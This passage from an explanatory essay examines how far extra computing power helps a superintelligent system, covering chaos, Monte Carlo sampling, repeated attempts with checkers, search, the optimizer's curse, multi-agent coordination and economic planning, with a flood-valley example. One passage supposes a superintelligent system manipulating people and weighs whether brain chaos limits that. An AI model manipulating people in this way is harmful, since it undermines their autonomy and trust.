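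This dependence on the past may explain why learned models do worst on record-breaking weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested them on records from 2018 to 2020, as Geekweek's *AI nie radzi sobie z ekstremalną pogodą. Zaskakujące wyniki badań* reports. The learned models often did better than ECMWF's physics model in ordinary conditions, but worse on the records. They underestimated temperatures in heatwaves, and their accuracy fell as the extremes grew. The equations of physics still apply to unprecedented weather, while a network's forecast tends to stay too close to the weather in its training data. This matters a great deal in the valley, where the worst flood may be unlike any before it.

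Learned models can also blur sharp features such as cold fronts. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* explains that training a model only to reduce its average error rewards safe, averaged predictions. The Met Office reduced the blurring in its model by training it to keep the right amount of energy at each scale, from small features to large ones.

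Most learned models also need a physics model to supply their starting conditions. ECMWF estimates the present state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a recent short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation, and its learned models start from this estimate. Developers are trying to reduce this dependence. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* describes a system that uses raw satellite data to make a new forecast every hour. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes one that predicts the weather directly from observations.

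### Chaos and the prediction horizon

However good the model is, small errors in its starting data may grow until they swamp the forecast. In a chaotic system, they grow exponentially. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast can go before the error becomes too large to accept:

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Here λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. In a time t, a small error becomes e^(λt) times as large. If errors double every two days, for example, λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who can accept an error 32 times the initial one then has a horizon of five doublings, or ten days. Halving the initial error adds only two days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds about 20.

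Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this to argue, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, that some abilities have a ceiling, even for a system with unlimited computing power. Their standard example is the atmosphere. They put the limit for detailed weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the same place do better. They also suggest that forecasts have improved at a steady pace because computing power and the difficulty of each further gain have both grown exponentially.

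More computing power can reduce some of the initial error by allowing a finer grid, more careful arithmetic, and better use of the available measurements. But errors also come from imprecise instruments, incomplete theories, outside influences that the model leaves out, and, at the smallest scales, heat and quantum effects. Once these sources dominate, extra hardware barely extends the prediction horizon.

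Even beyond the horizon, a chaotic system's average behaviour is often predictable. Nobody can predict the date of a flood ten years ahead, but the flood-forecasting system may still be able to estimate how many floods to expect in a century. Heninger and Johnson point out that this fails for some chaotic systems, because their averages also change unpredictably.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

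AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through a simple example. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. The gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. A ball bounces among them at constant speed, and the player wants to know where it will go.

Suppose the player's estimate of the ball's path is off by a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets its surface at a slightly different angle from the one expected. That difference is at least d/R, and the reflection doubles it to 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error is at least:

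L × 2d/R = (2 × 5/2) d = 5d

Each bounce therefore makes the error at least five times as large. If it starts at 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is at least 5^12 times as large, which is about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss the disk altogether.

With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a system could predict about three bounces of the ball. A measurement a million times more precise would add only eight or nine. Each further bounce would require a starting measurement five times more precise, which no amount of computing can supply. Predicting 24 bounces would mean knowing the starting position to about 4 × 10^-19 metres, thousands of times smaller than a proton. Because of the uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position that precisely would also make its velocity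 less certain.

The mathematics is sound, and it shows that a large increase in computing power can have almost no effect on a forecast. But AI Impacts is wrong to conclude from this that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

### Controlling what can't be predicted

AI Impacts explains that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the part of the table where the ball's path is chaotic, so they rarely need to predict it there.

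Another option is to intervene as the ball moves. Suppose a machine measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and can nudge it with a magnet after each bounce. The error grows to about half a millimetre before each correction, so it never compounds over 12 bounces. Engineers use similar fast feedback to hold the hot gas in a fusion reactor, which would otherwise escape almost at once. *Complexity no Bar to AI* includes a remark, usually credited to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

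Controlling a system in this way can take much less computation than forecasting it far ahead, but it needs good sensors, a way to act, and a processor close enough to respond in time. A data centre on the other side of the planet would respond too slowly to steer the pinball. For an agent that can control a process directly, a magnet may be more useful than more processors.

Control also has limits, because it works only while the agent stays in contact with the system and can push hard enough to correct errors. Nobody can yet steer a storm away from a valley, for example. In a chaotic system like the weather, a small push can have large effects later, but the agent can choose the right push only as far ahead as it can predict.

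An agent that can neither predict nor control an event can choose a plan that doesn't depend on it. The flood system can build an embankment high enough for any flood it considers likely, or persuade people to build their homes elsewhere, without forecasting which week the river will rise. But the embankment needs more earth and land than a temporary barrier that crews put up after a reliable warning, so better forecasts can still save other resources.

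The same distinction applies to people. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder for a superintelligent system to manipulate. They acknowledge that much of this is unsettled, since individual neurons can behave chaotically without the whole brain doing so. Even if they are right, the protection may be weak, because a salesperson can adjust the pitch after each reply without predicting the customer's every thought.

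### Data that nobody has collected

Missing data limit a model even when the system isn't chaotic. As with the old culvert drawings, more computing can't supply the missing information. If the same gauge readings fit both a blocked culvert and a clear one, someone has to inspect the culvert to find out which it is.

Weather forecasting depends on many measurements. Thompson and colleagues count more than 10,000 weather stations on the ground, 1,000 that measure the upper air, 7,000 ships, 3,000 specially equipped aircraft, 30 weather satellites, and hundreds of radars. If the grid becomes finer but the measurements don't, the model has to estimate much of the new detail. Some recent gains have come from using more of the available data. For example, Google feeds live satellite observations into WeatherNext 3 and trains it on readings from weather stations.

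Data also limit how many variables a system can learn about. A century of daily records from the valley contains about 36,500 days. In the compact model with 240 entries, each day provides one example for each of the 30 variables, so each entry has about 4,600 examples on average. In the complete table, each day falls into only one of the billion entries, so at least 99.99 per cent of them would be empty. A larger computer could easily store that table, but filling it in would require more years of records, or records from similar valleys.

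## Running more simulations

A system that can't add up a billion combinations of variables can sample them at random instead. For the valley with 30 yes-or-no variables, it would use the compact model to generate an imaginary valley, check whether the lower road floods, and repeat. If the road floods in 3,000 of 10,000 imaginary valleys, its chance of flooding is about 30 per cent. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with random inputs to estimate the spread of outcomes.

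The typical error of that estimate is about half a percentage point. It would be the same for a model with 3,000 variables, although each run would take longer.

### Averages and rare disasters

If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of σ (their typical distance from the average), the average of N independent runs has a typical error of σ/√N. If the river's peak level varies by about a metre from storm to storm, 100 runs give its average to within about 10 centimetres. Halving the error to 5 centimetres takes 400 runs, and reducing it to 1 centimetre takes 10,000.

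A thousand times the computing power therefore makes the error about 32 times smaller, even if the machines are far apart, because the runs don't depend on one another. But if the crews can raise the embankment only in steps of 50 centimetres, reducing the error from 10 centimetres to 1 will rarely change what they do.

Rare disasters need many more runs, because most runs contain no disaster and add little information about how often one happens. If the chance of disaster is p, the error as a fraction of p is:

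relative error = √((1 − p) / (pN))

Estimating a 1-in-2 chance to within a tenth of its value takes 100 runs. A 1-in-200 chance takes about 20,000, and a 1-in-10,000 chance takes about a million.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating the dangerous cases more often than they occur, then giving each one less weight to compensate. Suppose that only the heaviest 0.1 per cent of storms can break the embankment, and that a tenth of those do, so the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If the system simulates only the heaviest storms, it can estimate the one-in-ten chance to within a tenth of its value in 900 runs, which is about a thousandth of the computing it would need if it sampled from all storms. It then divides the estimate by 1,000 to get the overall chance.

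Simulating mostly heavy storms saves computation, but it works only if the system knows which storms are dangerous. If a moderate storm can also break the embankment when branches block a culvert, a system that simulates only heavy storms will miss that risk. It should keep some lighter storms in the sample, and it may still underestimate the risk if it draws too few of them.

### Finding the best of many plans

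When a system searches for a plan, the best result it finds matters, not the average. Suppose the number of homes saved by random plans for the valley follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 plans is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it saves about 115 homes. The best of 100 is about 2.5 above and saves about 125, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above and saves about 132. Trying 10,000 plans would add only about 6 more homes.

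These returns are slightly worse than logarithmic, but they assume that the values of plans follow a bell curve. If a few plans are vastly better than the rest, searching longer can be worth much more. For example, if the chance that a plan is worth more than v falls as 1/v², then searching 100 times as many plans makes the best one found about ten times as good.

Some tasks have only right and wrong answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

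1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 per cent. A system that is almost always wrong could therefore become reliable by trying many times. In practice, its attempts are seldom independent, and it has to recognise the right answer when it finds one.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows both problems in published results from many language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96 per cent of them, but the actual figure was 61 per cent because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Asking a different model helped less than expected because it tended to fail on the same problems. Mixing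 one pair of models gave a gain of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures had been independent.

A model can still solve many of the hard problems if it makes a very large number of attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. For one small model, coverage on the MATH benchmark rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44 per cent with 10,000. A hundredfold increase in computing thus cut the share of unsolved problems about elevenfold.

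However, a user wants one answer, so the model has to pick a right one from its 10,000 attempts. When it submitted its most common answer, it was right only about 43 per cent of the time. The accuracy of both voting and learned scoring systems stopped improving after about 100 attempts.

Iyengar gives a formula for what happens when a checker accepts some attempts and the system submits one of these at random. Let s be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, and a the chance that the attempt is both right and accepted. Then:

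chance of submitting a right answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose 20 per cent of attempts are right, and the checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Then 26 per cent of all attempts are accepted, including 18 per cent that are both right and accepted. Ten attempts contain a right answer 89 per cent of the time, but the system submits one only 66 per cent of the time. More attempts can't raise this above 69 per cent, because 31 per cent of the answers that the checker accepts are wrong.

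Checking each answer several times may not help, because checkers tend to repeat their mistakes. On a set of 500 MATH problems, at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change added 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

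A checker can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. One system that repairs software solved 32.5 per cent of its tasks in a single attempt. Filtering those attempts through a language model reduced this to 25.1 per cent, because the filter rejected some correct repairs and the system had no second attempt to use instead.

More capable models may need better checkers. On one set of programming problems, 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes look more like correct answers. If this trend continued, a superintelligent system would gain little from repeated attempts at tasks where it could check its answers only crudely, but much more where it could check them exactly, as with proofs in Lean.

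### Looking several moves ahead

A plan often has many steps, and the best next step depends on what could follow it. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible futures one at a time. The system picks a first move, plays further moves to some end point, and records how well things turned out. After many runs, it takes the first move whose simulated futures look best.

Sezener explains that the tree can leave out most possible futures and still support a good choice. The flood system may need only a small random sample of the possible rain patterns in the next hour. But the number of branches still multiplies with each step ahead, so it matters which ones the system simulates.

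A popular rule called UCT gives the next run to the branch with the highest value of:

average result so far + c × √(ln(total runs) / runs on this branch)

The constant c sets how strongly the rule favours branches that have had few runs. Suppose c is 1 and the system has done 100 runs. Branch A has had 80 of them, with an average result of 0.6, and branch B has had 20, with an average of 0.5. The rule scores A at 0.84 and B at 0.98, so B gets the next run. If B continues to do badly, its score falls and most of the later runs go to A.

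UCT finds the best move if it has unlimited time, but Sezener points out that it explores too little when time is short. UCT comes from gambling problems in which every bad choice loses real money, so it avoids branches that are likely to give poor results. But a bad result in a simulation does no harm, and it can be useful if it changes the final choice. Hay and colleagues improved UCT by using the value of information to choose only the first move of each simulation.

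Search greatly improved game-playing programs in the 2010s. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched before each move, and 3,055 when it played the move its neural network ranked highest without searching. By the Elo formula, the version without search would score on average about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

In the same year, the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Noam Brown, who built it with Tuomas Sandholm, later said that about 20 seconds of search improved a poker program as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Probably nobody built the larger model, so the comparison must be an extrapolation.

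AlphaGo Zero also used search in training. The network learned to predict which moves the search would choose, so later searches started from better guesses.

Recent gains from redirecting runs have been much smaller in language models that write programs. Iyengar replayed a method that stops work on a problem once the tests accept a program, then gives the unused attempts to other problems. With the same total budget, it solved 0.56 percentage points more of the problems than a fixed plan. The method solved about as many problems as the fixed plan with 5 to 25 per cent less computing when the saved attempts were left unused. Most of the problems were too hard for every model tested, so redirecting attempts could achieve little.

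A program can simulate Go and poker without error because they also have exact rules, but there is no complete set of rules for how a river or the people who live beside it will behave.

### Simulation in human experts

People run simulations too, although very small ones. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts. An experienced firefighter usually recognises a situation and knows at once what to do. If the situation is unfamiliar, the firefighter may imagine attaching a rescue harness to different parts of a trapped person's body and consider whether each part could bear the force.

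According to Klein, such mental simulations involve about three causes and six steps, perhaps because people can't keep more in mind. One professor used only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market economy. His forecast was fairly accurate, but it missed how slowly the government would close unproductive plants. Less skilled experts named only two of the variables and didn't simulate anything.

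Sotala argues that an AI could do much better by including more causes and following many lines of inquiry at once. It could also write its simulation down as an explicit model, compare the results with what actually happened, and correct the parts that were wrong. In the Polish example, it could add the government's caution as a fourth variable.

Some of the evidence comes from a forecasting contest that Philip Tetlock ran. Its best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. They considered many reasons for and against each outcome, but combined them by judgement. One explained a forecast about Saudi oil policy by saying that the question "felt no-ish". Sotala suggests that a proper simulation could combine such reasons better. Forecasters also did better in teams, so parallel work may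 help.

This supports the claim that people are far from the limits of prediction, but it is weaker evidence that acquiring a lot of hardware would help. Sotala acknowledges that the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. If a few well-chosen variables explain most of their advantage, choosing variables well matters more than being able to consider thousands. Sotala also warns that human working memory isn't like computer memory, so adding chips wouldn't automatically let an AI hold a larger problem in mind.

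A simulation also depends on the model behind it. An AI can practise Go against itself because it can simulate the game perfectly, but when it simulates a conversation, the imaginary person behaves as the AI already expects people to behave. It needs outside data to check these expectations. Sotala thinks recorded conversations and videos online could supply much of this data. They would be more useful for predicting how people usually behave than how a particular mayor will respond to a new plan for the valley.

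### More runs or a finer model

A simple formula shows how the flood system should choose between many runs of a crude model and fewer runs of a detailed one.

Suppose the model divides the valley into blocks of width h. Because the blocks are too coarse, every run is wrong in the same direction by about bh^p. Here b is a constant, and p describes how quickly this error shrinks as the blocks get smaller. Using only N storms adds random error as well, so:

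squared error = b²h^(2p) + σ²/N

Smaller blocks make each run slower. If one run takes h^(−d) units of computing, then N runs take C = N × h^(−d). For a model that gets finer in all three dimensions of space and in time, d is 4. Replacing N with C × h^d gives:

squared error = b²h^(2p) + σ²h^(−d)/C

Larger blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is smallest where its slope with respect to h is zero, which happens when:

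h^(2p+d) = dσ² / (2pb²C)

The best block width therefore shrinks as C^(−1/(2p+d)), and the error, which is the square root of the total, falls as C^(−p/(2p+d)). With p = 2 and d = 4, the error falls as C^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much computing power. A thousandfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a factor of only 5.6, compared with 32 when random variation is the only source of error.

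Suppose the coarse blocks and the random variation each contribute an error of 10 centimetres, for a combined error of about 14. If the system uses 16 times as much computing, all of it for more runs, the random error falls to 2.5 centimetres, but the combined error is still 10.3. Using it all for smaller blocks gives the same result. The best choice is four times as many runs, each using four times as much computing, which reduces both errors to 5 centimetres and the combined error to about 7.

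A better method can avoid much of this extra computing. In multilevel Monte Carlo, the system runs most storms through the crude model and a few through both models to estimate how much to correct the crude results. Both models usually give similar results for the same storm, so a few runs are enough. In favourable cases, halving the error takes only slightly more than four times the computing.

The formula assumes that the model would be exactly right if its blocks were small enough. Suppose the model leaves something out, so its average river peak is 3.5 metres when the real average is 4. After 100 runs, the system's estimate is about 3.5 metres, with a random error of 10 centimetres. Increasing the number of runs to 10,000 cuts the random error to 1 centimetre, but the estimate is still about half a metre too low.

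### The optimiser's curse

Even if a model's errors are random and average zero, the plan that looks best is likely to be one whose value the model overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

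The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the one with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best. Some of the original paper's figures for this were wrong, but the pattern remained after Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007).

Suppose again that plans for the valley save 100 homes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The system now scores each plan by simulating a single storm, so each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 20.

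| Plans examined | Homes saved by the best plan | Score of the plan that looks best | Homes that plan really saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 134 | 107 |
| 100 | 125 | 156 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 172 | 114 |

Examining more plans still helps, but the predicted benefit rises much faster than the real one. With 1,000 plans, the system predicts it will save 72 more homes than average but saves only 14 more. If it used these predictions to decide whether to buy more computers, it would greatly overestimate the computers' value.

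titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* shows how a plan can also rank above a better one simply because its estimate is less reliable. Suppose an ordinary embankment scores 115 with a typical error of 5, and an untested barrier scores 125 with a typical error of 20. The barrier looks better, but with an error that large, its score is a weak predictor of how many homes it will save.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for such plans, and to move unreliable estimates further. If m is the average plan's worth, τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true worth, and σ is the typical error of the score, the adjusted estimate is:

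m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (score − m)

With m = 100 and τ = 10, the embankment's estimate falls from 115 to 112 and the barrier's falls from 125 to 105, so the system should build the embankment. An article published a year after Smith and Winkler's used a similar statistical approach, as one of its writers recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026).

Companies have the same problem when they test product changes on randomly chosen users and keep the changes that seem to work best. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026) adjusted estimates in this way but let the size of the adjustment vary with the features of each experiment, and they report less bias than with existing methods. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether a company wants to know how much its chosen change is worth or to choose the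 right change.

All these corrections need some idea of what is typical. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* objects that this requirement is often unrealistic, and that people shouldn't try to express every kind of uncertainty as a precise probability. The objection is weak for embankments, because engineers have built thousands of them. It is much stronger for a barrier made from a material that nobody has used before, because the system would have to guess both m and τ.

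Another precaution is to choose a plan using one set of storms and then test it on a new set. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that a plan chosen for its results on one sample will tend to look too good on that sample. The new storms give a fair estimate of what the chosen plan will do. The system can use this estimate to spot a poor plan before it starts building, although the test doesn't improve the plan itself.

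The curse also affects how a system should use extra computing power. Suppose it has tested ten plans on one storm each and now gets 16 times the computing power. If it tests 160 plans on one storm each, the plan it chooses will save about 112 homes on average, compared with about 114 if it tests the original ten on 16 storms each. It could do better by testing many plans roughly and then running more storms on the most promising ones.

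None of this protects against a mistake in the model, and a wider search can make such a mistake more dangerous. If the model leaves out a weak stretch of embankment, a plan that sends floodwater towards it will look unusually good. The more plans the system examines, the more likely it is to find that one. Simulating new storms won't reveal the problem, because the simulations use the same model.

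## Coordinating many agents

A thousand machines can simulate a thousand storms without exchanging any data, because no storm depends on another. Responding to a real flood is harder to divide, because one crew may need a pump that another is using, and closing a gate upstream changes what everyone downstream should do. Extra hardware can still help by running more AI agents at once, but the agents then have to spend some of their effort coordinating.

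*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) distinguishes between adding copies of the same agent, which run side by side, and adding agents with different roles. In the valley, one agent might follow the weather, another keep track of the pumps, and a third write evacuation notices. A single system can also act as a central planner, assigning work to machines and people. The paper compares growing groups of agents with growing firms, whose average costs often fall at first and later rise.

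An operator can load a trained AI model onto a second machine in minutes, with everything it has learned, whereas a town that needs another experienced flood engineer may have to wait years while someone trains. Hardware may therefore be the only limit on the number of AI workers, although another copy is useful only if there is work for it.

### Amdahl's law

If part of a job has to happen in sequence, extra workers can't speed up that part. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and the resulting formula is called Amdahl's law. Let s be the share of the work that is serial, and suppose N workers divide the rest equally:

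speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose an evacuation plan would take one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are serial work that can't be split among agents. Nineteen agents can do the other 95 hours of work in 5 hours, so the plan is ready in 10 hours, or 10 times faster. A thousand agents can do that work in about 6 minutes, so the plan is ready in about 5.1 hours, or about 19.6 times faster. No number of agents can make the job more than 20 times faster, because the serial work still takes 5 hours.

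At this point, shortening the serial part helps much more than adding agents. If a faster processor or a better method halved that part, 1,000 agents would finish in about 2.6 hours. But some serial steps have little to do with computing, such as waiting for concrete to set or for the mayor to sign an order.

The limit matters less if the job grows with the number of workers. Suppose the 5 serial hours go into rules that apply everywhere, and each valley then needs 95 hours of planning. A thousand agents could plan for 1,000 valleys in 100 hours, about 950 times as fast as one agent, which would need 95,005 hours.

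### Communication between agents

Amdahl's law leaves out the time workers spend communicating. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents have 45 possible links and 1,000 agents have 499,500. If each of the 1,000 agents sent every other agent a 100-token update each hour, each would have to read 99,900 tokens an hour, and the group would read about 100 million.

A hierarchy needs far fewer links. If every agent except the top one reports to a single supervisor, and no supervisor has more than ten direct reports, 1,000 agents fit into four levels with 999 links. Each agent then has to read at most 11 updates an hour, or 1,100 tokens.

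However, a message between two agents at the bottom may have to pass through six links, and the supervisors must shorten what they pass on. A supervisor that condenses ten 100-token reports into a single 100-token report leaves out nine-tenths of the text. A report of a loose grille on one culvert may never reach the agent at the top, even if the grille is about to cause a flood.

### Planning with separate information

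When agents can't share what they see, planning their actions can be extremely hard, even in advance. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares three versions of the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected reward over a fixed number of steps.

| Who acts | What they can see | Complexity | Time for an exact solution |
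|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The whole situation | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent | Part of it | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known methods |
| Two or more agents | A different part each | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential in the worst case |

NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no method can solve them in polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Experts believe the same is true of NP-complete problems but have not proved it.

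A small example shows why separate information makes coordination hard. Two pump crews have no radio. Every hour, each crew sees whether its own gauge is high or low, then either pumps or waits. A three-hour plan for one crew has to specify an action for each of 14 possible sequences of readings, so each crew has 16,384 possible plans, and the two crews together have about 268 million pairs of plans. Adding a fourth hour raises the number of pairs to about 1.2 × 10^18.

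A single agent that could see both gauges would also have many possible plans, but it could work out the best action for each situation separately. The crews can't, because each crew's best action depends on what the other would do after each reading it might have seen.

Bernstein and colleagues prove their result by turning a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. Each of two agents learns one position on a grid and has to name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. If the two positions are next to each other, the tiles have to match. The agents can be sure of succeeding only if they agree beforehand on a consistent tiling of the entire grid. Giving the agents their positions on a grid of about a trillion squares takes only 80 steps, but their plan has to cover every square.

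This result applies to exact solutions in the worst case, and many real problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies types of problem that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P. In some of those where the agents work towards a definite goal, a program can find the best plan in polynomial time.

When agents have different goals, even one that knows exactly what everyone wants may also be unable to work out a stable outcome for a large game. One kind of stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one, if players can choose at random. But finding one is PPAD-complete even for two players, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes in its survey of such results. PPAD problems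 always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every case.

### What copies can share

Copies of one system can avoid some of these problems. If they all want the same outcome, they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to lie to one another. They also don't need a difficult search for a Nash equilibrium. The plan that best serves their shared goal is one, since no copy could improve the result by changing only its own part. If two copies have 1,000 options each, they only need to find the highest value in a table of a million combinations.

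Copies of a system don't always share a goal. Two copies share one if both want to save as many homes as possible in the valley, but if each wants to protect its own district, they may compete for pumps.

Shared memory helps when agents have different information. If a communication channel makes every observation public, the agents' problem becomes a single agent's problem, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* With a working radio, for example, the two pump crews could follow one plan based on both gauges. But Goldman and Zilberstein found that communication didn't reduce the worst-case difficulty of any type of problem they studied. Both findings can hold if sending messages takes time or other resources, because the agents then have to work out which messages are worth sending.

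Even if the copies shared all their information as soon as they had it, they would still have a very large number of joint plans to consider. Some steps would still have to happen in order, and signals would still take time to travel between distant machines. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, as repeated attempts by one model do, so a thousand of them may all miss the same weak embankment. The crews and landowners in the valley can't share the system's memory, and they may have different goals.

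### The economic planning debate

In the twentieth century, economists argued about whether one planner could run an economy as well as a market does. A superintelligent system that directed large numbers of machines and people would face much the same problem.

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could imitate a market by trial and error. The board would set prices for machines and materials and tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. It would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

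In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main difficulty in planning an economy is getting the information. If all the facts were in one place, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But many of the facts concern a particular place and moment, such as which machine is idle today or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics lump these details together, so a central planner never sees them. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

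Those people also need to know what is happening elsewhere, and they get this information from prices in a very compact form. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it. They don't have to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Lange came to think that computers had changed the argument. In 1967 he described the market as a kind of computing device from before the electronic age, and asked why planners shouldn't solve the equations directly. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), a computer scientist and an economist who had been making a case for planning since 1989, replied to Hayek that modern communications and data storage have removed much of the old obstacle to planning. Their planners would measure each product's cost by the labour used to make it and its inputs. They accept that planners can't know in advance what consumers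 would buy in every situation, and they would set aside some labour for experiments with new products.

The labour calculation is quite easy for a modern computer. If each of 12 million products needs 100 others, one pass through the equations takes about 1.2 billion multiplications, and repeated passes make the answer more accurate. Similar equations give the amount of every material needed to produce a chosen set of final goods. The resulting plan is consistent, meaning that supplies match needs, but it may be far from the best one.

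Finding the best plan takes much more computing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimates how much in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The essay looks at linear programming, a method for maximising output when, for example, twice the inputs always give twice the output. If a plan has n quantities to choose and m constraints, and can differ from the best plan by ε, the best general methods need a number of operations proportional to:

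(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, n, the computing time grows as n^3.5. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan needs a separate quantity for each product in each place. With 1,000 places, the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years.

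A system ten million times as fast could finish in under an hour if it could divide the work perfectly. If each product then needed a million combinations of place and date, the same system would take about three million years. A central planner could therefore use almost any amount of hardware, but the returns would be poor. A thousand times the computing power would let it handle only about seven times as many quantities.

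Accepting a less accurate answer hardly helps, because allowing an error of one in a hundred instead of one in a million still leaves a third of the work. Calculating only the prices and letting managers do the rest doesn't help either, because nobody knows how to find the best prices any faster than the best plan. Fixed costs make the problem even harder. A flight needs a crew whether it carries one passenger or a hundred, and no general method deals well with large numbers of such costs.

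Dividing the economy into parts would save far more time. On Shalizi's assumptions, 1,000 computers could each plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But no plan would account for the others, even though they all drew on the same workers and materials. Shalizi observes that each computer would then be very much like a firm, and that prices would be a way to make its plan partly account for the others.

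Hayek expected even a single mind with all the data to use something like prices, because it couldn't reconsider the whole plan after every small change. A superintelligent system might therefore divide its work among many parts and set internal prices for pumps, electricity and computing time. It could also put sensors and copies of itself wherever the work is done, which weakens Hayek's argument that central planners lack local knowledge. The argument remains strong for knowledge that people keep to themselves. As Shalizi points out, people lie to planners about what they have and what they can produce, and there is no good mathematical remedy for that.

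### Teams of language models

Developers already run teams of language models, so researchers can measure what coordination achieves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team about as many tokens in total as a single agent.

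Each team had one of four structures. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had a coordinating agent that divided up the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. For each task, the table compares the best and worst structures with a single agent. The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. In finance, for example, the best team succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for the single agent.

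| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 80.8% higher | 57% higher |
| Web research | 31.8% | 9.2% higher | 35% lower |
| Office work | 62.9% | 5.6% higher | 11% lower |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 1.7% higher | 19.2% lower |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 2.1% lower | 14.9% lower |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 39.1% lower | 70.0% lower |

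Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all the tasks and structures. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so the small differences there mean little.

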